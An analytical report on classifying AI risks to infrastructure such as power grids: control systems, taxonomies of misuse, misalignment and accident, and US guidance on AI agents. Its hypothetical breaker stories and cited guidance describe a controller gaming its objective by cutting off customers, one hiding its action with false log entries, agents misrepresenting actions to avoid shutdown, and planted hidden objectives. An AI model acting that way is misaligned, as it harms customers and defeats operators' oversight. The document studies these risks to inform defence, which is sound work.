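# Misuse, misalignment and accident in claims about AI risk to critical infrastructure

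## Infrastructure control systems and the AI used in them

Critical infrastructure consists of the systems whose loss would seriously harm a society, such as power, water, transport and communications. Engineers have applied statistical models and machine learning to these systems for many years, and operators are now adding large language models (LLMs), the kind of AI behind chatbots. People who warn that AI threatens infrastructure may have different events in mind, so it helps to sort their warnings by pathway, the causal route by which AI contributes to a harm. Pathways are identified by whose intention, if anyone's, drives the harm. In misuse, a person deliberately uses AI to cause harm. In misalignment, an AI system pursues a goal, or a way of reaching a goal, that its developers and operators did not intend. In an accident, AI contributes to harm through error, defect or bad deployment,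 with no attacker and no unintended goal.

Whether a warning is about misuse, misalignment or accident, the harm usually has to involve a physical device, for example a pump stopping or a breaker opening. How easily that can happen depends on the control systems that operate the device and on how much of the work their owners have given to AI.

### From the operator's screen to the pump

Operational technology (OT) means the computers and networks that monitor or control physical equipment, as opposed to office IT. The *Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security* (2023), from the US standards agency NIST, describes the parts of an OT system.

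Suppose an operator at a water utility wants to raise the level in a hilltop tank. She enters a new target level, or set point, at a screen in the control center. The screen passes it to a control server, the hub of a supervisory control and data acquisition (SCADA) system, which gathers readings from sites spread over a wide area and sends commands back to them. The server transmits the set point by radio, cable, telephone line or satellite to a pumping station some miles away. The station has a programmable logic controller (PLC), a small industrial computer that directly runs equipment such as pumps, valves and breakers. The PLC compares the set point with the reading from a level sensor and, because the level is below the set point, starts the pump. It then repeatedly reads the sensor and adjusts the motor, while the server requests data from it every few seconds or every minute. A command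 to an electrical substation travels in much the same way, with a circuit breaker in place of the pump.

Several safeguards can stop the command before it does damage. Engineers program the SCADA software with the range of values they consider acceptable, and they can write similar limits into the PLC. Interlocks block a dangerous action or shut equipment down, regardless of the controller's commands. At the pumping station, an interlock might be a switch that cuts the motor when the inlet pipe runs dry. On a power grid, protective relays can trip a breaker using their own local programming, without waiting for the control center. Chemical plants, refineries and nuclear sites often add a safety instrumented system, a separate set of sensors, logic and valves that brings the process to a safe state once a reading crosses a preset threshold. As a last resort, a worker at the station can take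 the pump out of automatic operation and run it by hand.

An interlock's value depends on its independence from the ordinary controls. Designers used to keep safety systems physically and logically separate from those controls, so that a fault in one could not disable the other. Some newer products let the two communicate, and a single vendor may combine them in one device. An interlock also guards only against the hazard it was designed for. Opening a breaker is a legitimate action, for example, so a relay will not block it just because it cuts power to a hospital.

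Large outages can therefore grow out of steps that are each safe for the equipment, even if no interlock fails. NIST gives the example of a failure in the microwave link that carries a transmission network's SCADA traffic. Without monitoring and control, a large generator may go offline and a substation may lose power. The imbalance can then spread into a blackout that affects refineries, pipelines and water treatment.

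### How OT differs from office IT

OT commonly stays in service for 10 to 15 years by NIST's figures, and sometimes longer, while office computers last three to five. Many OT owners therefore depend on operating systems whose makers no longer issue patches, and some of their equipment lacks encryption, error logging or password protection. Even when a patch exists, a flaw that an office would fix within days can remain in a plant for far longer. The vendor and the owner both have to test the patch, and the owner has to plan an outage days or weeks ahead because restarting a controller can mean stopping the process it runs.

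OT also has different priorities from office IT, where security mainly protects the confidentiality and integrity of data, and a short interruption is usually tolerable. In OT, human safety comes first and protection of the process second, and even a moment's downtime may be unacceptable. A routine office security measure, such as locking a user out after several wrong passwords, could be dangerous in OT if it kept an operator from responding to an emergency.

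Isolation once made up for some of these weaknesses. Older OT used proprietary protocols on specialized hardware with few outside connections. Owners have since moved to Ethernet, internet protocols and wireless links, partly so that the business side can monitor production. In one of NIST's sample layouts, the corporate network has access to every control center.

AI is hard to fit into this setting. *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), by the US cybersecurity agency CISA and eight US and foreign partner agencies, lists some of the reasons. Old equipment often lacks the computing power and standard data formats that AI needs, and AI systems may be too slow for a control loop. Some control systems must also respond on time and in the same way every time, but LLM developers usually build some randomness into their models, so the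 same input can produce different outputs.

### Four roles, in order of authority

An AI system that predicts tomorrow's electricity demand poses different problems from one that opens breakers, even if both make the same number of mistakes. The main roles for AI, from least to most authority, are forecasting, advising operators, acting after human approval, and controlling equipment directly.

AI forecasting is in everyday use. ERCOT, which manages about 90 percent of the Texas electric load, had two machine-learning forecasting tools in service by August 2025, according to its review *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* (2025). They predict how much charge the grid's batteries hold and how much power large flexible customers will draw, from two hours to a week ahead. The South Carolina utility Santee Cooper announced in September 2026 that it was working with Google on weather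 and demand forecasts, according to Utility Dive's article collection *Trendline on AI in the Power Sector*. Its chief financial officer, Tami Wilson, said that a one-degree variance in the forecast can shift demand by about 100 megawatts, and that a utility short of power in extreme weather could pay up to $100,000 an hour for emergency supply. People commit money and generating capacity based on these forecasts, though the forecasts do not control equipment directly.

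Some AI advice calls for a quick decision, and some allows more time. *Utilities turn to AI to manage rising power demand — from AI* (Wilden, 2026) reports that utilities also use the slower kind, having AI rank which equipment to maintain first. An engineer who gets a poor recommendation about a transformer usually has time to check it.

AI tools that give control-room operators fast advice when something goes wrong are mostly still in development. In 2025 ERCOT listed such advice among potential applications of LLMs, with the example of a model recommending when to cut off some customers to save the rest of the grid. In July 2026, *AI Is Usually Cast as a Grid Burden* (Larson 2026) reported that the US Department of Energy's Genesis Mission was funding AI tools to support grid operators in real time. PJM, which runs the grid across much of the mid-Atlantic and part of the Midwest, held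 a meeting on such uses in October 2026. The AI tool its chief strategy officer cited as already working, HyperQ, is used outside the control room to review applications from power projects that want to connect to the grid.

An AI system's advice can also have more influence in practice than its formal status suggests. An operator with two minutes to decide may have no practical way to check a recommendation. Checking afterward may be no easier. One expert told Wilden that few utilities would be able to retrace an AI system's inputs, its actions and the reasons for them. CISA and its partners also warn that staff who rely on AI may gradually lose the skill to run equipment by hand, which would leave fewer people able to use manual control even where it is still formally available.

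The clearest commercial example of action after human approval is on the customer's side of the grid. Emerald AI sells software that coordinates cuts in the power use of data centers. The software turns a utility's request into specific changes to computing, cooling or backup power. The company's head of product told Utility Dive in June 2026 that utilities "retain full dispatch authority" and that both parties agree in advance on the size, notice, frequency and duration of the cuts. People approve a range of actions beforehand, and the software chooses among them. This is looser than having a person approve each step, and how much protection it gives depends on how well the parties defined the range.

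Every PLC controls equipment directly through software. Older controllers follow rules that an engineer wrote, while the behavior of newer ones can come from training on data. According to CISA and its partners, some modern PLCs already run lightweight pre-trained models for local jobs such as spotting anomalies, balancing loads and keeping equipment in a known safe state. The agencies expect vendors to build more AI into devices, including functions that modify control.

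Grid operators who have spoken publicly say they are not giving an LLM or an AI agent direct control of a grid. PJM's Khan (2026) wrote in *First GridAdvance Summit Explores Applying AI to the RTO*, "We're not talking about autonomous operation of the grid." CISA and its partners advise owners to limit AI's active control of OT without a human in the loop, and say LLMs "almost certainly should not" make safety decisions there. More ambitious ideas are at the research stage. ERCOT's survey of possible uses across the industry includes reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error, for regulating grid frequency and restoring power after a blackout.

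Researchers working on LLMs for the grid often design systems that limit what the model does. *LLMs and Agentic AI Systems for Smart Grids* (Rojas, Albassam and colleagues, 2026) proposes a design in which the LLM only interprets a request and decides which tools to call, while established engineering software does every calculation. A separate check compares the result with physical and operating limits before an operator sees any number. If the check fails, the system retries a limited number of times and then reports failure. The paper presents test results for this design, but it also states that agents' skills "have barely reached" engineering work that demands verified calculation.

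All of these examples come from electric power, mostly in the United States, and even there the information is incomplete. In September 2026 the New York Public Service Commission ordered the state's utilities to file a complete inventory of their AI uses, noting that the actual extent "remains unclear", as Utility Dive reported. Since even the utilities' regulator did not know the full extent of their AI use, the lack of public reports of AI in direct control is only modest evidence that there is none.

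### AI agents in the office

An AI agent is an AI system that chooses and carries out a series of actions with tools, with little step-by-step human direction. In *Engineering Trustworthy Agentic AI for Critical Systems*, Al-Refai, Shahbaz and colleagues (2026) describe a basic cycle in which the agent observes its surroundings, reasons about what to do, acts, and updates its memory. Unlike traditional automation, which repeats sequences that someone designed, an agent can compose new ones, so its errors can build up from one cycle to the next, and some of its actions may be impossible to undo.

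Utilities are introducing AI agents in their business operations. Santee Cooper's Wilson said the utility would use them to "execute multi-step processes autonomously", while people kept responsibility for risk management. Santee Cooper declined to tell Utility Dive which processes these would be. Agents for engineering work are at the prototype stage. *Skill-Based AI Agents for Power-System Studies* (2026) connects agents to PSS/E, a Siemens program that grid engineers use to simulate power systems. Written skill files set out the steps of each study, how to check its results and what to do if something fails.

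These agents can affect a PLC without being connected to it. An engineer might rely on an agent's flawed study to choose a relay setting, and the relay could later trip when it shouldn't or fail to trip when it should. An agent with an employee's permissions may also be able to reach the control center if the corporate network has access to it. To close this network route, CISA and its partners recommend sending data out of OT in one direction only, so that an AI system can analyze the data without a standing connection back in. One-way transfer doesn't stop an engineer from relying on a flawed study, and the main safeguard against that is the engineer's own review.

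### The parts of a risk claim

A complete risk claim identifies who or what acts, the mechanism, the access used, the consequence and its probability. The claim that "AI could take down the grid" leaves out most of this information, which an engineer or regulator would need to respond. The usual definition of risk, which CISA and its partners adopt, covers only probability and consequence, combining the probability of an event with the magnitude of its consequences. Knowing the actor, mechanism and access shows where the probability comes from and which barrier might lower it.

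Santee Cooper's figures give a modest example. The actor is a forecasting model that nobody has attacked and has no goal of its own. The mechanism is an error in the temperature it predicts for a freezing morning. The model has no access to equipment, so the error affects the grid through staff who arrange too little power in advance. The consequence is a bill of up to $100,000 an hour. The claim still needs an estimate of how many such mornings to expect in a winter, which the utility could make from its own forecasting record.

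A claim that the consequence would be a regional blackout needs a much fuller explanation of access. It has to show how the actor gets from a forecast or an office network to the breakers, and why relays, backup controls and substation workers do not contain the damage. The probability depends just as much on the actor. If an intruder had tampered with the weather data, the emergency power would cost the same per hour, but the utility's record of accidental forecasting errors would be almost useless for estimating how often to expect such tampering.

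## Defining misuse, misalignment and accident

Researchers divide AI risks into categories differently, so two investigators can agree on every fact about a blackout and still disagree about whether to call it an accident. Google DeepMind's scheme is a useful starting point because its definitions are unusually explicit and some of its examples come from infrastructure.

### DeepMind's four areas

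*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) is mainly about artificial general intelligence (AGI), which it defines as AI that matches highly skilled people on a wide range of non-physical tasks, but its four risk areas apply to AI in general. To group risks that call for similar countermeasures, the paper sorts them largely by which actor, if any, has bad intent.

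Misuse means that a user intentionally has an AI system cause harm, against the developer's intent. For example, a hacker might use an AI system to help attack critical infrastructure. Misalignment means that the AI system itself knowingly causes harm against the developer's intent. A mistake is a short sequence of outputs that directly causes harm, when the AI system did not know that it would. For example, an AI agent running a power grid might not know that a transmission line needs maintenance, overload it and burn it out, causing an outage. If the agent had known that the line needed maintenance and overloaded it anyway, against its developers' wishes, the outage would count as misalignment.

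The remaining area, structural risk, covers harms that arise from the interaction of several people, organizations or AI systems. No change to one person's behavior or to one system's alignment or safety controls would have prevented them. The idea goes back to *Thinking About Risks From AI* (2019), in which Zwetsloot and Dafoe objected that people who divide AI risks into misuse and accidents tend to look only at the last step before the harm.

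Their main example is the fatal crash of an Uber self-driving car in 2018. Commentators first blamed the car's vision system, but investigators found that it had detected the victim early enough for the emergency brake to prevent the crash. Engineers had switched the brake off because they feared an overly sensitive one would make the car look bad next to competitors' cars. They were also under pressure to impress a new chief executive who was reportedly considering cutting the project, and better vision software would not have removed that pressure.

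Structural pressure can contribute to misuse, misalignment or accident. A utility that rushes an AI controller into service may leave it with a weak password, an unintended goal or an untested defect. The three pathways differ in whose intention drives the harm, so it makes sense to treat structural pressure as an underlying cause rather than a fourth pathway.

Shah and colleagues warn that their areas are neither mutually exclusive nor exhaustive. For instance, a misaligned AI system might recruit a criminal to help it copy its own weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) out of the developer's control, which would combine misalignment with misuse. In *On Google's Safety Plan*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, writing as thezvi, called the scheme "a taxonomy of fault" and said it misses cases where a person makes an understandable mistake and the AI faithfully carries it out. If an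 operator types the wrong breaker number and an AI agent opens that breaker, nobody has bad intent and the AI has done what the operator asked.

The definition of misuse has another gap, because it requires the user to act against the developer's intent. A military that built its own model to attack an enemy's grid would be both developer and user, so the attack would fall outside the definition. It makes more sense to count such an attack as misuse, whoever built the system.

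The authors left mistakes out of the rest of their paper because they were concerned with harm severe enough to significantly damage humanity, and they judged that ordinary safety engineering makes a mistake on that scale very unlikely. A blackout in one city is far below that threshold, so utilities can infer little from that judgment about how much to worry about mistakes.

### Other places to draw the lines

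DeepMind's scheme puts each risk under a heading, whereas *The AI Risk Repository* (Slattery, Saeri and colleagues, 2026) classifies each risk in three separate ways. The researchers, from MIT and elsewhere, collected 1,725 risks from 74 published documents. For each risk, they recorded the entity that causes it (a human, an AI or other), whether the outcome is intentional, and whether it occurs before or after deployment. An outcome counts as intentional if it is an expected result of pursuing a goal.

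The most common combination, at 18 percent, was a human intentionally causing harm after deployment, which is close to misuse. An AI unintentionally causing harm after deployment, which is close to an accident, made up 14 percent. An AI intentionally causing harm after deployment, the nearest match to misalignment, made up 5 percent. These figures measure what authors write about, not what happens in the world. The coders recorded how each document presented a risk, so the same event could receive different codes if two authors described it differently. Slattery and colleagues note that they have not tested whether outsiders would assign the same codes.

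The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026), written with advice from experts nominated by more than 30 countries and international organizations, uses a broader grouping. It divides risks into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks, such as effects on the labor market. Malfunctions include both reliability failures, such as fabricated information or faulty code, and loss of control. Grouping these together makes some sense because in both cases AI typically departs from what people intended without an attacker's involvement. But it puts an AI that misreads a map in the same category as one that resists being shut down.

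"Loss of control" is also a poor substitute for "misalignment", because it describes an outcome. Bengio and colleagues use it for scenarios in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. They note that a person could deliberately direct an AI system to bring this about, so misuse can also cause loss of control. Misalignment can also occur without loss of control in this sense, for example if operators switch off a misaligned grid controller within a minute.

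*The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) divides risks into misuse, misalignment and systemic risks. It treats accidents as one of several "risk amplifiers" that make all of these more likely and more severe, rather than as a separate category. Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019) used "accident" more broadly, to mean any harm from an AI system behaving in unintended ways, which would include most of what people now call misalignment. An older estimate of "accident risk" may therefore cover both accidents and misalignment.

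### Three questions about one breaker

An investigator can apply the definitions by asking three questions about an event:

1. Did a person set out to cause the harm? If that person used AI to do it, the event involves misuse. If the person manipulated or disabled an AI system that an operator relied on, it involves an attack on an AI system.
2. Did an AI system pursue a goal, or a way of reaching a goal, that its developers and operators did not intend? If so, the event involves misalignment.
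3. Did AI contribute through an error, a defect or bad deployment that neither an attacker nor an unintended goal explains? If so, the event involves an accident.

Asking all three questions is worthwhile even after answering yes to one, because an event is a mixed case if two or more pathways each contributed to the harm.

Suppose an AI system opens a circuit breaker and blacks out a district. The investigator should first check that the blackout was unwanted, since operators sometimes cut off some customers to save the rest of the grid. If it was unwanted, the investigator can learn very little from the command alone, because any of the following six explanations could fit.

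In one story, an extortionist hires an attacker, who uses an AI agent to break into the utility's control network and open the breaker. This is misuse. The agent did what its user wanted and may have worked perfectly.

In another, the utility's own AI controller opens the breaker because an attacker has made a sensor falsely report a dangerous overload. This is an attack on an AI system. If water leaking into the sensor had caused the same false reading, the blackout would be an accident. The controller would have sent the same command in both cases, so the investigator would have to examine the sensor to tell them apart.

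The controller might instead have an outdated map of the network. Technicians have rewired the area, but the map still shows the breaker feeding an empty depot. The controller opens the breaker for routine work, and the district loses power. This is an accident, much like DeepMind's overloaded line, and the behavior should stop once someone corrects the map.

In the next story, the map is right but the objective is badly chosen. Engineers trained the controller to minimize the minutes that power lines spend above their rated load, but forgot to penalize it for cutting off customers. On a hot evening, the controller disconnects customers because that is the surest way to relieve an overloaded line. This is specification gaming, which means scoring well on the stated objective in a way that defeats its purpose. It counts as misalignment because nobody intended the controller to reach its target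 that way.

The controller might also open the breaker for the same reason but conceal this by recording the event as an automatic relay trip, which the operators do not reverse. This is also misalignment if the false entry is part of how the controller reaches its target. A single false entry could instead be a fabrication of the kind that Bengio and colleagues list among reliability failures. False entries would be stronger evidence of misalignment if they appeared only for actions that operators would have reversed.

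In the last story, a utility's agent offers cheap power whenever a line has spare capacity. A charging company's agent responds by starting thousands of car chargers at once, the line overloads, and the utility's agent opens the breaker to protect it. Each agent did what its owner intended, but nobody foresaw how the two would interact. This is an accident because there was no attacker and neither agent pursued an unintended goal.

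The table compares these answers with the ones that the published definitions seem to give.

| Story | Pathway | Shah and colleagues | Bengio and colleagues | Slattery and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hired attacker | Misuse | Misuse | Malicious use | Human, intentional |
| Falsified sensor | Attack on an AI system | No clear fit | Malicious use or malfunction | Human, intentional |
| Wrong map | Accident | Mistake | Malfunction | Human or AI, unintentional |
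| Badly chosen objective | Misalignment | Misalignment | Malfunction | Depends on the description |
| Concealment | Misalignment | Misalignment | Malfunction | AI, intentional |
| Two agents | Accident | Mistake or structural risk | Malfunction | Other, unintentional |

The falsified sensor is hard to classify in DeepMind's scheme. It does not fit misuse, because the attacker is not the controller's user. The controller did not know that it was doing harm, which suggests a mistake, but Shah and colleagues describe mistakes as cases with no adversary. Grey and Segerie solve the problem by counting attacks on AI systems as misuse. That is reasonable if the only question is who intended the harm, but it puts attackers who use AI in the same category as those who attack it.

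The blackout involving the two agents is also hard to classify. Interaction between AI systems suggests a structural risk, but a short delay in the charging agent alone would have prevented the blackout, so the event doesn't meet DeepMind's test for one. Shah and colleagues add that structural risks develop slowly enough to leave plenty of time to counteract them, whereas this overload happened in a single evening.

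Real events may combine these categories. An attacker who learned of the controller's badly chosen objective could switch on a large load, knowing that the controller would respond by cutting off the district. This would be a mixed case because the blackout would require both the attacker's plan and the controller's unintended way of reaching its target.

Grace (2020), in *Misalignment and misuse*, defines misuse, misalignment and accident by who wanted the bad outcome, and argues that mixtures of misuse and misalignment naturally result from how people adopt AI. In Grace's example, a businessman named Bob is deciding whether to buy an AI system that plans strategy. The system would save his business, but he suspects that systems like it will control everything within a few hundred years. He buys it anyway. The AI systems end up satisfying their own strange values, but only because people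 like Bob chose them.

Bob expects the harm but doesn't aim at it, and the definitions differ on how to classify such cases. Slattery and colleagues would call the outcome intentional, because he expected it. Under the three questions, his choice is not misuse, because he did not set out to cause harm. The same goes for a utility manager who installs a cheap controller knowing that it will sometimes black out a district by mistake. The resulting blackout is an accident through bad deployment, but that classification doesn't rule out blame, and a court might well find the manager negligent.

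### What it means for an AI to know

DeepMind distinguishes misalignment from mistakes by whether the AI system "knowingly" causes harm. Shah and colleagues define "knowingly" in an unusual way that avoids relying on a theory of machine belief. They call behavior misaligned if it causes harm for an *intrinsic reason* that the designers would not endorse. An intrinsic reason is a factor that the AI system could in principle predict, so it has to be present in the system or its training process. The system need not be able to put this factor into words. It is enough if researchers could train a probe, a simple tool that reads a model's internal activity, to detect it.

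An *extrinsic reason* lies in the AI's environment. In the paper's example, an AI tells a normally funny joke to someone who is at a funeral. The joke is a mistake because the harm depends on a fact the AI did not have. By contrast, a loan-assessment model that has learned to mark down applicants from a minority group is misaligned, even if nothing in it resembles a plan or a conscious belief.

An advantage of this definition is that researchers can look for misalignment in the model itself, whereas judging a mistake requires knowing about the model's surroundings. But the definition can give odd results. The paper lists incorrect training data among the intrinsic reasons. If the breaker controller looks up the wrong map in a database, the error is outside the system and the blackout is a mistake. But the blackout seems to count as misalignment if the controller learned the same wrong map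 during training, because the error is then inside the system. A defender of the definition could reply that the controller had no way to predict that the map was out of date, which would make the reason extrinsic, and the wording allows either reading.

Other definitions of misalignment do not require knowledge. For Bengio and colleagues, a system is misaligned if it has a propensity to behave in ways that conflict with the intentions of its developers, its users or, depending on the context, society. This is easy to observe but very broad. It covers even a controller with a wrong map, which will behave in ways its developers did not intend whenever the map misleads it. Asking whether the system pursues an unintended goal avoids both problems, since the map error is then an accident wherever it is stored, but it is hard to decide what counts as a goal.

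### Whether a simple controller can have a goal

Even a small program trained to run a substation could be said to have goals, though this may sound strange. Bengio and colleagues describe an experiment with a similarly simple system, in which researchers trained an AI agent to collect a coin in a video game and always put the coin in the same place. When they later moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old location. Bengio and colleagues call this goal misgeneralization, meaning that the agent drew the wrong general lesson from its training, though a skeptic could say that it had only learned a habit.

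How the agent responds when circumstances change can help settle this. If someone blocked its usual path and it found another way to the old location, it would make sense to call reaching that location its goal. If it kept walking into the obstacle, "habit" would be the better word. The test doesn't require consciousness or beliefs. Even the PLC from the water utility passes it in a modest way, because it keeps the tank at the set point when demand rises or a pipe leaks. The PLC is not misaligned, because an operator chose the set point. On this view, many simple machines have goals, and the important question is whether anyone intended them.

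Repeated trials offer another clue. *The Hot Mess of AI* (2026) separates a model's errors into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

Bias is the tendency to make the same wrong choice each time, and variance is the tendency to choose inconsistently. The share of error that comes from variance measures how incoherent the errors are. The paper compares failures dominated by bias to misalignment and failures dominated by variance to industrial accidents. Suppose engineers replay the hot evening 100 times in a simulator. A controller that opens the same wrong breaker every time has high bias, while one that opens a different breaker each time has high variance.

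High variance in a system's errors is fairly good evidence that no stable goal is causing them. High bias is much weaker evidence of a stable goal, because a controller with a wrong map would also open the same wrong breaker 100 times. To find the cause, engineers would have to correct the map, for example, and see whether the behavior persisted.

### A bad objective: misalignment or design error?

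The controller that cuts off customers to relieve its lines did what its engineers trained it to do, but they wrote a bad objective. Shah and colleagues treat such failures as misalignment, though one could instead call the blackout a design error and group it with other accidents. They list specification gaming as one of the two sources of misalignment, alongside goal misgeneralization. Grey and Segerie agree, describing misaligned systems as ones that "work exactly as programmed" but pursue goals that conflict with what people actually wanted.

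Both labels are accurate. "Design error" explains how the controller came to have its objective, and "misalignment" describes how it behaves as a result. The behavior matters more to an operator who has to stop the next blackout. If the operator locks the breaker closed, the controller may open a different one, because disconnecting customers elsewhere can still reduce the minutes of overload. A simple rule that opens the breaker at 80 amps because an engineer mistyped 180 will keep making that error, but it will not open a different breaker if that one is locked. It is reasonable to call the rule's failure an accident and the controller's failure misalignment, even though both began with a human error.

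The boundary is not sharp. A trained controller that can operate only one breaker has no other way to reach its target, so it may behave exactly like the mistyped rule. The label then makes little difference to the operator, at least until someone connects the controller to more equipment.

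## How government guidance sorts AI risks to infrastructure

Government agencies also have to sort these risks into categories to advise utilities. Most of their schemes cover attackers clearly, but they differ much more in how they treat an AI system that pursues a goal nobody intended.

### Homeland Security's three categories

In October 2023 President Biden signed an executive order directing the federal agencies responsible for each infrastructure sector to assess the risks of using AI there, as the Georgetown research center CSET describes in *Securing Critical Infrastructure in the Age of AI*. These agencies and some independent regulators completed their assessments in January 2024. CISA then looked for patterns across all 16 sectors and sorted the risks into three types. Its parent department, the Department of Homeland Security (DHS), published the result in April 2024 as *Mitigating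 AI Risk*, guidelines for infrastructure owners and operators.

Industrial Cyber's *US DHS delivers safety and security guidelines to secure critical infrastructure* gives definitions of three categories of AI risk. *Attacks using AI* are AI-enhanced physical attacks or cyberattacks on infrastructure. *Attacks targeting AI systems* are aimed at AI that supports infrastructure. *Failures in AI design and implementation* are deficiencies in the planning, structure or execution of an AI tool that lead to malfunctions affecting operations.

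The first category matches misuse, and the second matches attacks on AI systems. DHS puts everything that happens without an attacker in the third. An incident belongs there if someone planned, built or ran the tool badly, regardless of what the tool was pursuing.

The assessments behind the categories help explain this. The agencies identified more than 150 beneficial uses of AI, most commonly predictive AI. They reported that their sectors had adopted AI mainly for functions that were already partly automated, and described more complex uses as a future prospect. They expected adversaries to use AI to expand existing cyber tactics. Little of this resembles an agent that chooses its own sequence of actions. The categories record what officials foresaw at the start of 2024, so they don't show how often each kind of event occurs.

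DHS used the same three categories again in November 2024, in its *Roles and Responsibilities Framework for Artificial Intelligence in Critical Infrastructure*. Water Power Magazine lists them as AI misuse, attacks on AI systems and design flaws. The framework added a division of labor among cloud providers, AI developers, infrastructure operators, civil society and public bodies. It has no category for misalignment, but it recommends that developers evaluate their models for dangerous capabilities and align them with "human-centric values".

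Both documents were voluntary and have since lost their political backing. President Trump revoked the 2023 order on January 20, 2025, according to a US Code note on CustomsMobile. The same week, Axios reported in *Board firings, loyalty tests thin out U.S. government's cyber bench* (2025) that the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) had dismissed every member of its advisory boards. One was the AI Safety and Security Board, which DHS had consulted on the November framework. DHS then abolished the board itself in its *Notice of Termination of Discretionary Federal Advisory Committees* (2025).

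Revoking the order did not automatically withdraw the advice, and the policy tracker Digital Policy Alert lists the framework as adopted (*DHS roles and responsibilities framework for Artificial Intelligence in critical infrastructure*). DHS had planned to update the framework over time, according to WaterISAC's *DHS Unveils Framework for the Safe and Secure Deployment of AI* (2024), but the board that might have helped revise it no longer exists. A utility can still use the three categories as voluntary advice from a previous administration.

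### A fourth category, and a scheme without causes

The Department of Energy published an assessment in April 2024, *Potential Benefits and Risks of Artificial Intelligence for Critical Energy Infrastructure*. Three of its four risk categories resemble those of DHS: hostile applications of AI, adversarial attacks against AI, and unintentional failure modes. The fourth is compromise of the AI software supply chain, in which an attacker tampers with a model, its data or its software before the utility installs it.

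Supply-chain compromise counts as an attack on an AI system when risks are sorted by pathway. A separate heading is still useful to a utility because the attack happens where its own security staff cannot watch. They can guard a control room against intruders, but they depend largely on their choice of vendor and the terms of the contract for protection against a tampered model.

A tampered model is also hard to classify. Suppose an attacker trains a hidden objective into a breaker controller, and the controller later pursues it in service. The event looks like a mix of misuse and misalignment, although the controller has the unintended goal only because the attacker put it there.

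The Energy Department's emphasis has changed since then. Its *Artificial Intelligence For Operationally Resilient Technologies and Systems* describes a program, now run by the department's cybersecurity office, that aims to drive innovation in AI for energy security. The department presents the program as aligned with President Trump's AI policies.

The principles for AI in OT that CISA and its partners issued in December 2025 are organized differently, by what an owner should do rather than by the causes of risk. The four principles are to understand AI, consider whether and how to use it in OT, set up governance and assurance, and build in oversight and failsafes. The document also discusses particular risks, such as the loss of manual skills.

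This approach suits an owner deciding whether to install a product. A one-way data link keeps a forecasting model from sending commands to a pump whether the model is faulty, hijacked or pursuing a goal of its own, so the owner can install the link without knowing which of these is most likely. The principles are less help to someone deciding how much to spend on each danger, because that depends on how likely each one is.

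### Official guidance on AI agents in 2026

Official guidance on agents does name misaligned behavior. The main example is *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, which the Australian Signals Directorate wrote with CISA, the US National Security Agency (NSA) and the cybersecurity centers of Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. The agencies published it on May 1, 2026, for readers that include infrastructure operators. It covers agents in IT environments and refers owners of OT to the December 2025 principles. An announcement in HSToday, *CISA and Partners Release Guide to Secure Adoption of Agentic AI*, lists "behavioral misalignment" among the risks.

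The guidance has five groups of risks:

- Privilege risks come from giving an agent more access than its task requires.
- Design and configuration risks come from insecure setup, such as checking an agent's permissions only once, when it starts.
- Behavior risks cover agents that act unexpectedly, cause harm or become exploitable.
- Structural risks come from the connections among agents, tools and outside components. Shah and colleagues use the same term in a different sense.
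- Accountability risks arise because it can be hard to trace what caused an agent's action.

The behavior group includes the heading "Goal misalignment and unintended behaviour". The agencies give the example of an agent that is told to maximize a system's uptime and disables security updates because they require a reboot, which they call specification gaming. Under a neighboring heading on deception, they warn that an agent may misrepresent its actions to avoid being shut down or constrained.

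The behavior group also includes accidents and misuse. The same passage on goals covers agents that misunderstand an ambiguous instruction, which would usually be an accident. Another passage covers attackers who manipulate an agent with malicious inputs. In the scenario that illustrates the whole group, a malicious insider asks a software-update agent to install a patch and "clean up the firewall logs". The agent has permission to delete the logs, so it does. The harm came from a person who deliberately misused the agent, which pursued no goal of its own.

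The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners list "rogue agents" under structural risks and use the term for agents that an attacker has compromised, for example through stolen credentials or a tampered supply chain. This label is also misleading for anyone looking for misalignment, because in ordinary speech a rogue agent might be one that has escaped its owner's control to pursue its own ends. Two officials could agree that their utility faces a "rogue agent" problem when one means an attack and the other means misalignment.

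A second document, NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (October 2026), distinguishes more sharply between kinds of risk. It uses "super intelligence" or "SI" where earlier documents have "AI", but the change of name does not indicate how capable a system is. President Trump signed an order replacing the older term on September 29, according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026). Stanciuc (2026), in *Trump orders US agencies to call AI ‘super intelligence’*, reported that the president's science adviser had 60 days to draft a legal definition.

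The October document defines an "SI control incident" as an event in which one or more agents take significant uninstructed actions that compromise the explicit or implicit limits an operator has set to define the task or maintain human oversight. An action is uninstructed if neither the operator nor an adversary directed it. If an attacker slips an instruction into the agent's inputs or plants a hidden trigger in the model, the agencies treat the resulting action as instructed and do not count it as the primary cause of a control incident. For reporting purposes, the tampered breaker controller's action would therefore count as instructed.

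NIST, NSA and CISA also explain that a control incident has an AI system as its source, while a cybersecurity incident has a computer system or its information as its target. An agent that breaks into another company's network without being told to would cause both. A control incident need not involve computer intrusion, and one of the agencies' examples is an agent that manipulates physical actuators in unauthorized ways. Actuators turn commands into movement, as the motor on a valve does, so the definition covers equipment in a pumping station.

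This is the closest official category to misalignment, but the two have different boundaries. Of the breaker stories, the one about concealment fits easily, because false log entries undermine human oversight. The controller that cuts off customers to meet a badly chosen target fits only if doing so breaks a limit its operators had set, even implicitly. The controller with the wrong map probably doesn't fit, because opening that breaker was within its task. But if the same map sent an agent to a substation outside its assigned area, that could count as a control incident, even though the cause was an ordinary error.

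The ten practices are voluntary and mainly address organizations that train or evaluate highly capable agents, but the agencies say the practices may also apply to those who deploy such agents. A utility that buys an agent for maintenance planning could therefore use the definition.

The third document, CISA's *Defending Against Malicious Use of Agentic Offensive Frameworks* (2026), is a November 30 alert about misuse alone. In it, the agency warned that attackers are using AI agents to make intrusions faster and more numerous, including at critical infrastructure organizations. In less than seven weeks, CISA had put its name to separate guidance on agents that follow an attacker's instructions and agents that act without instructions. In practice it was treating these as two problems, though it had not issued a new general scheme.

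### How law defines severe AI harm

The laws add a threshold of harm, and some of them pay little attention to causes.

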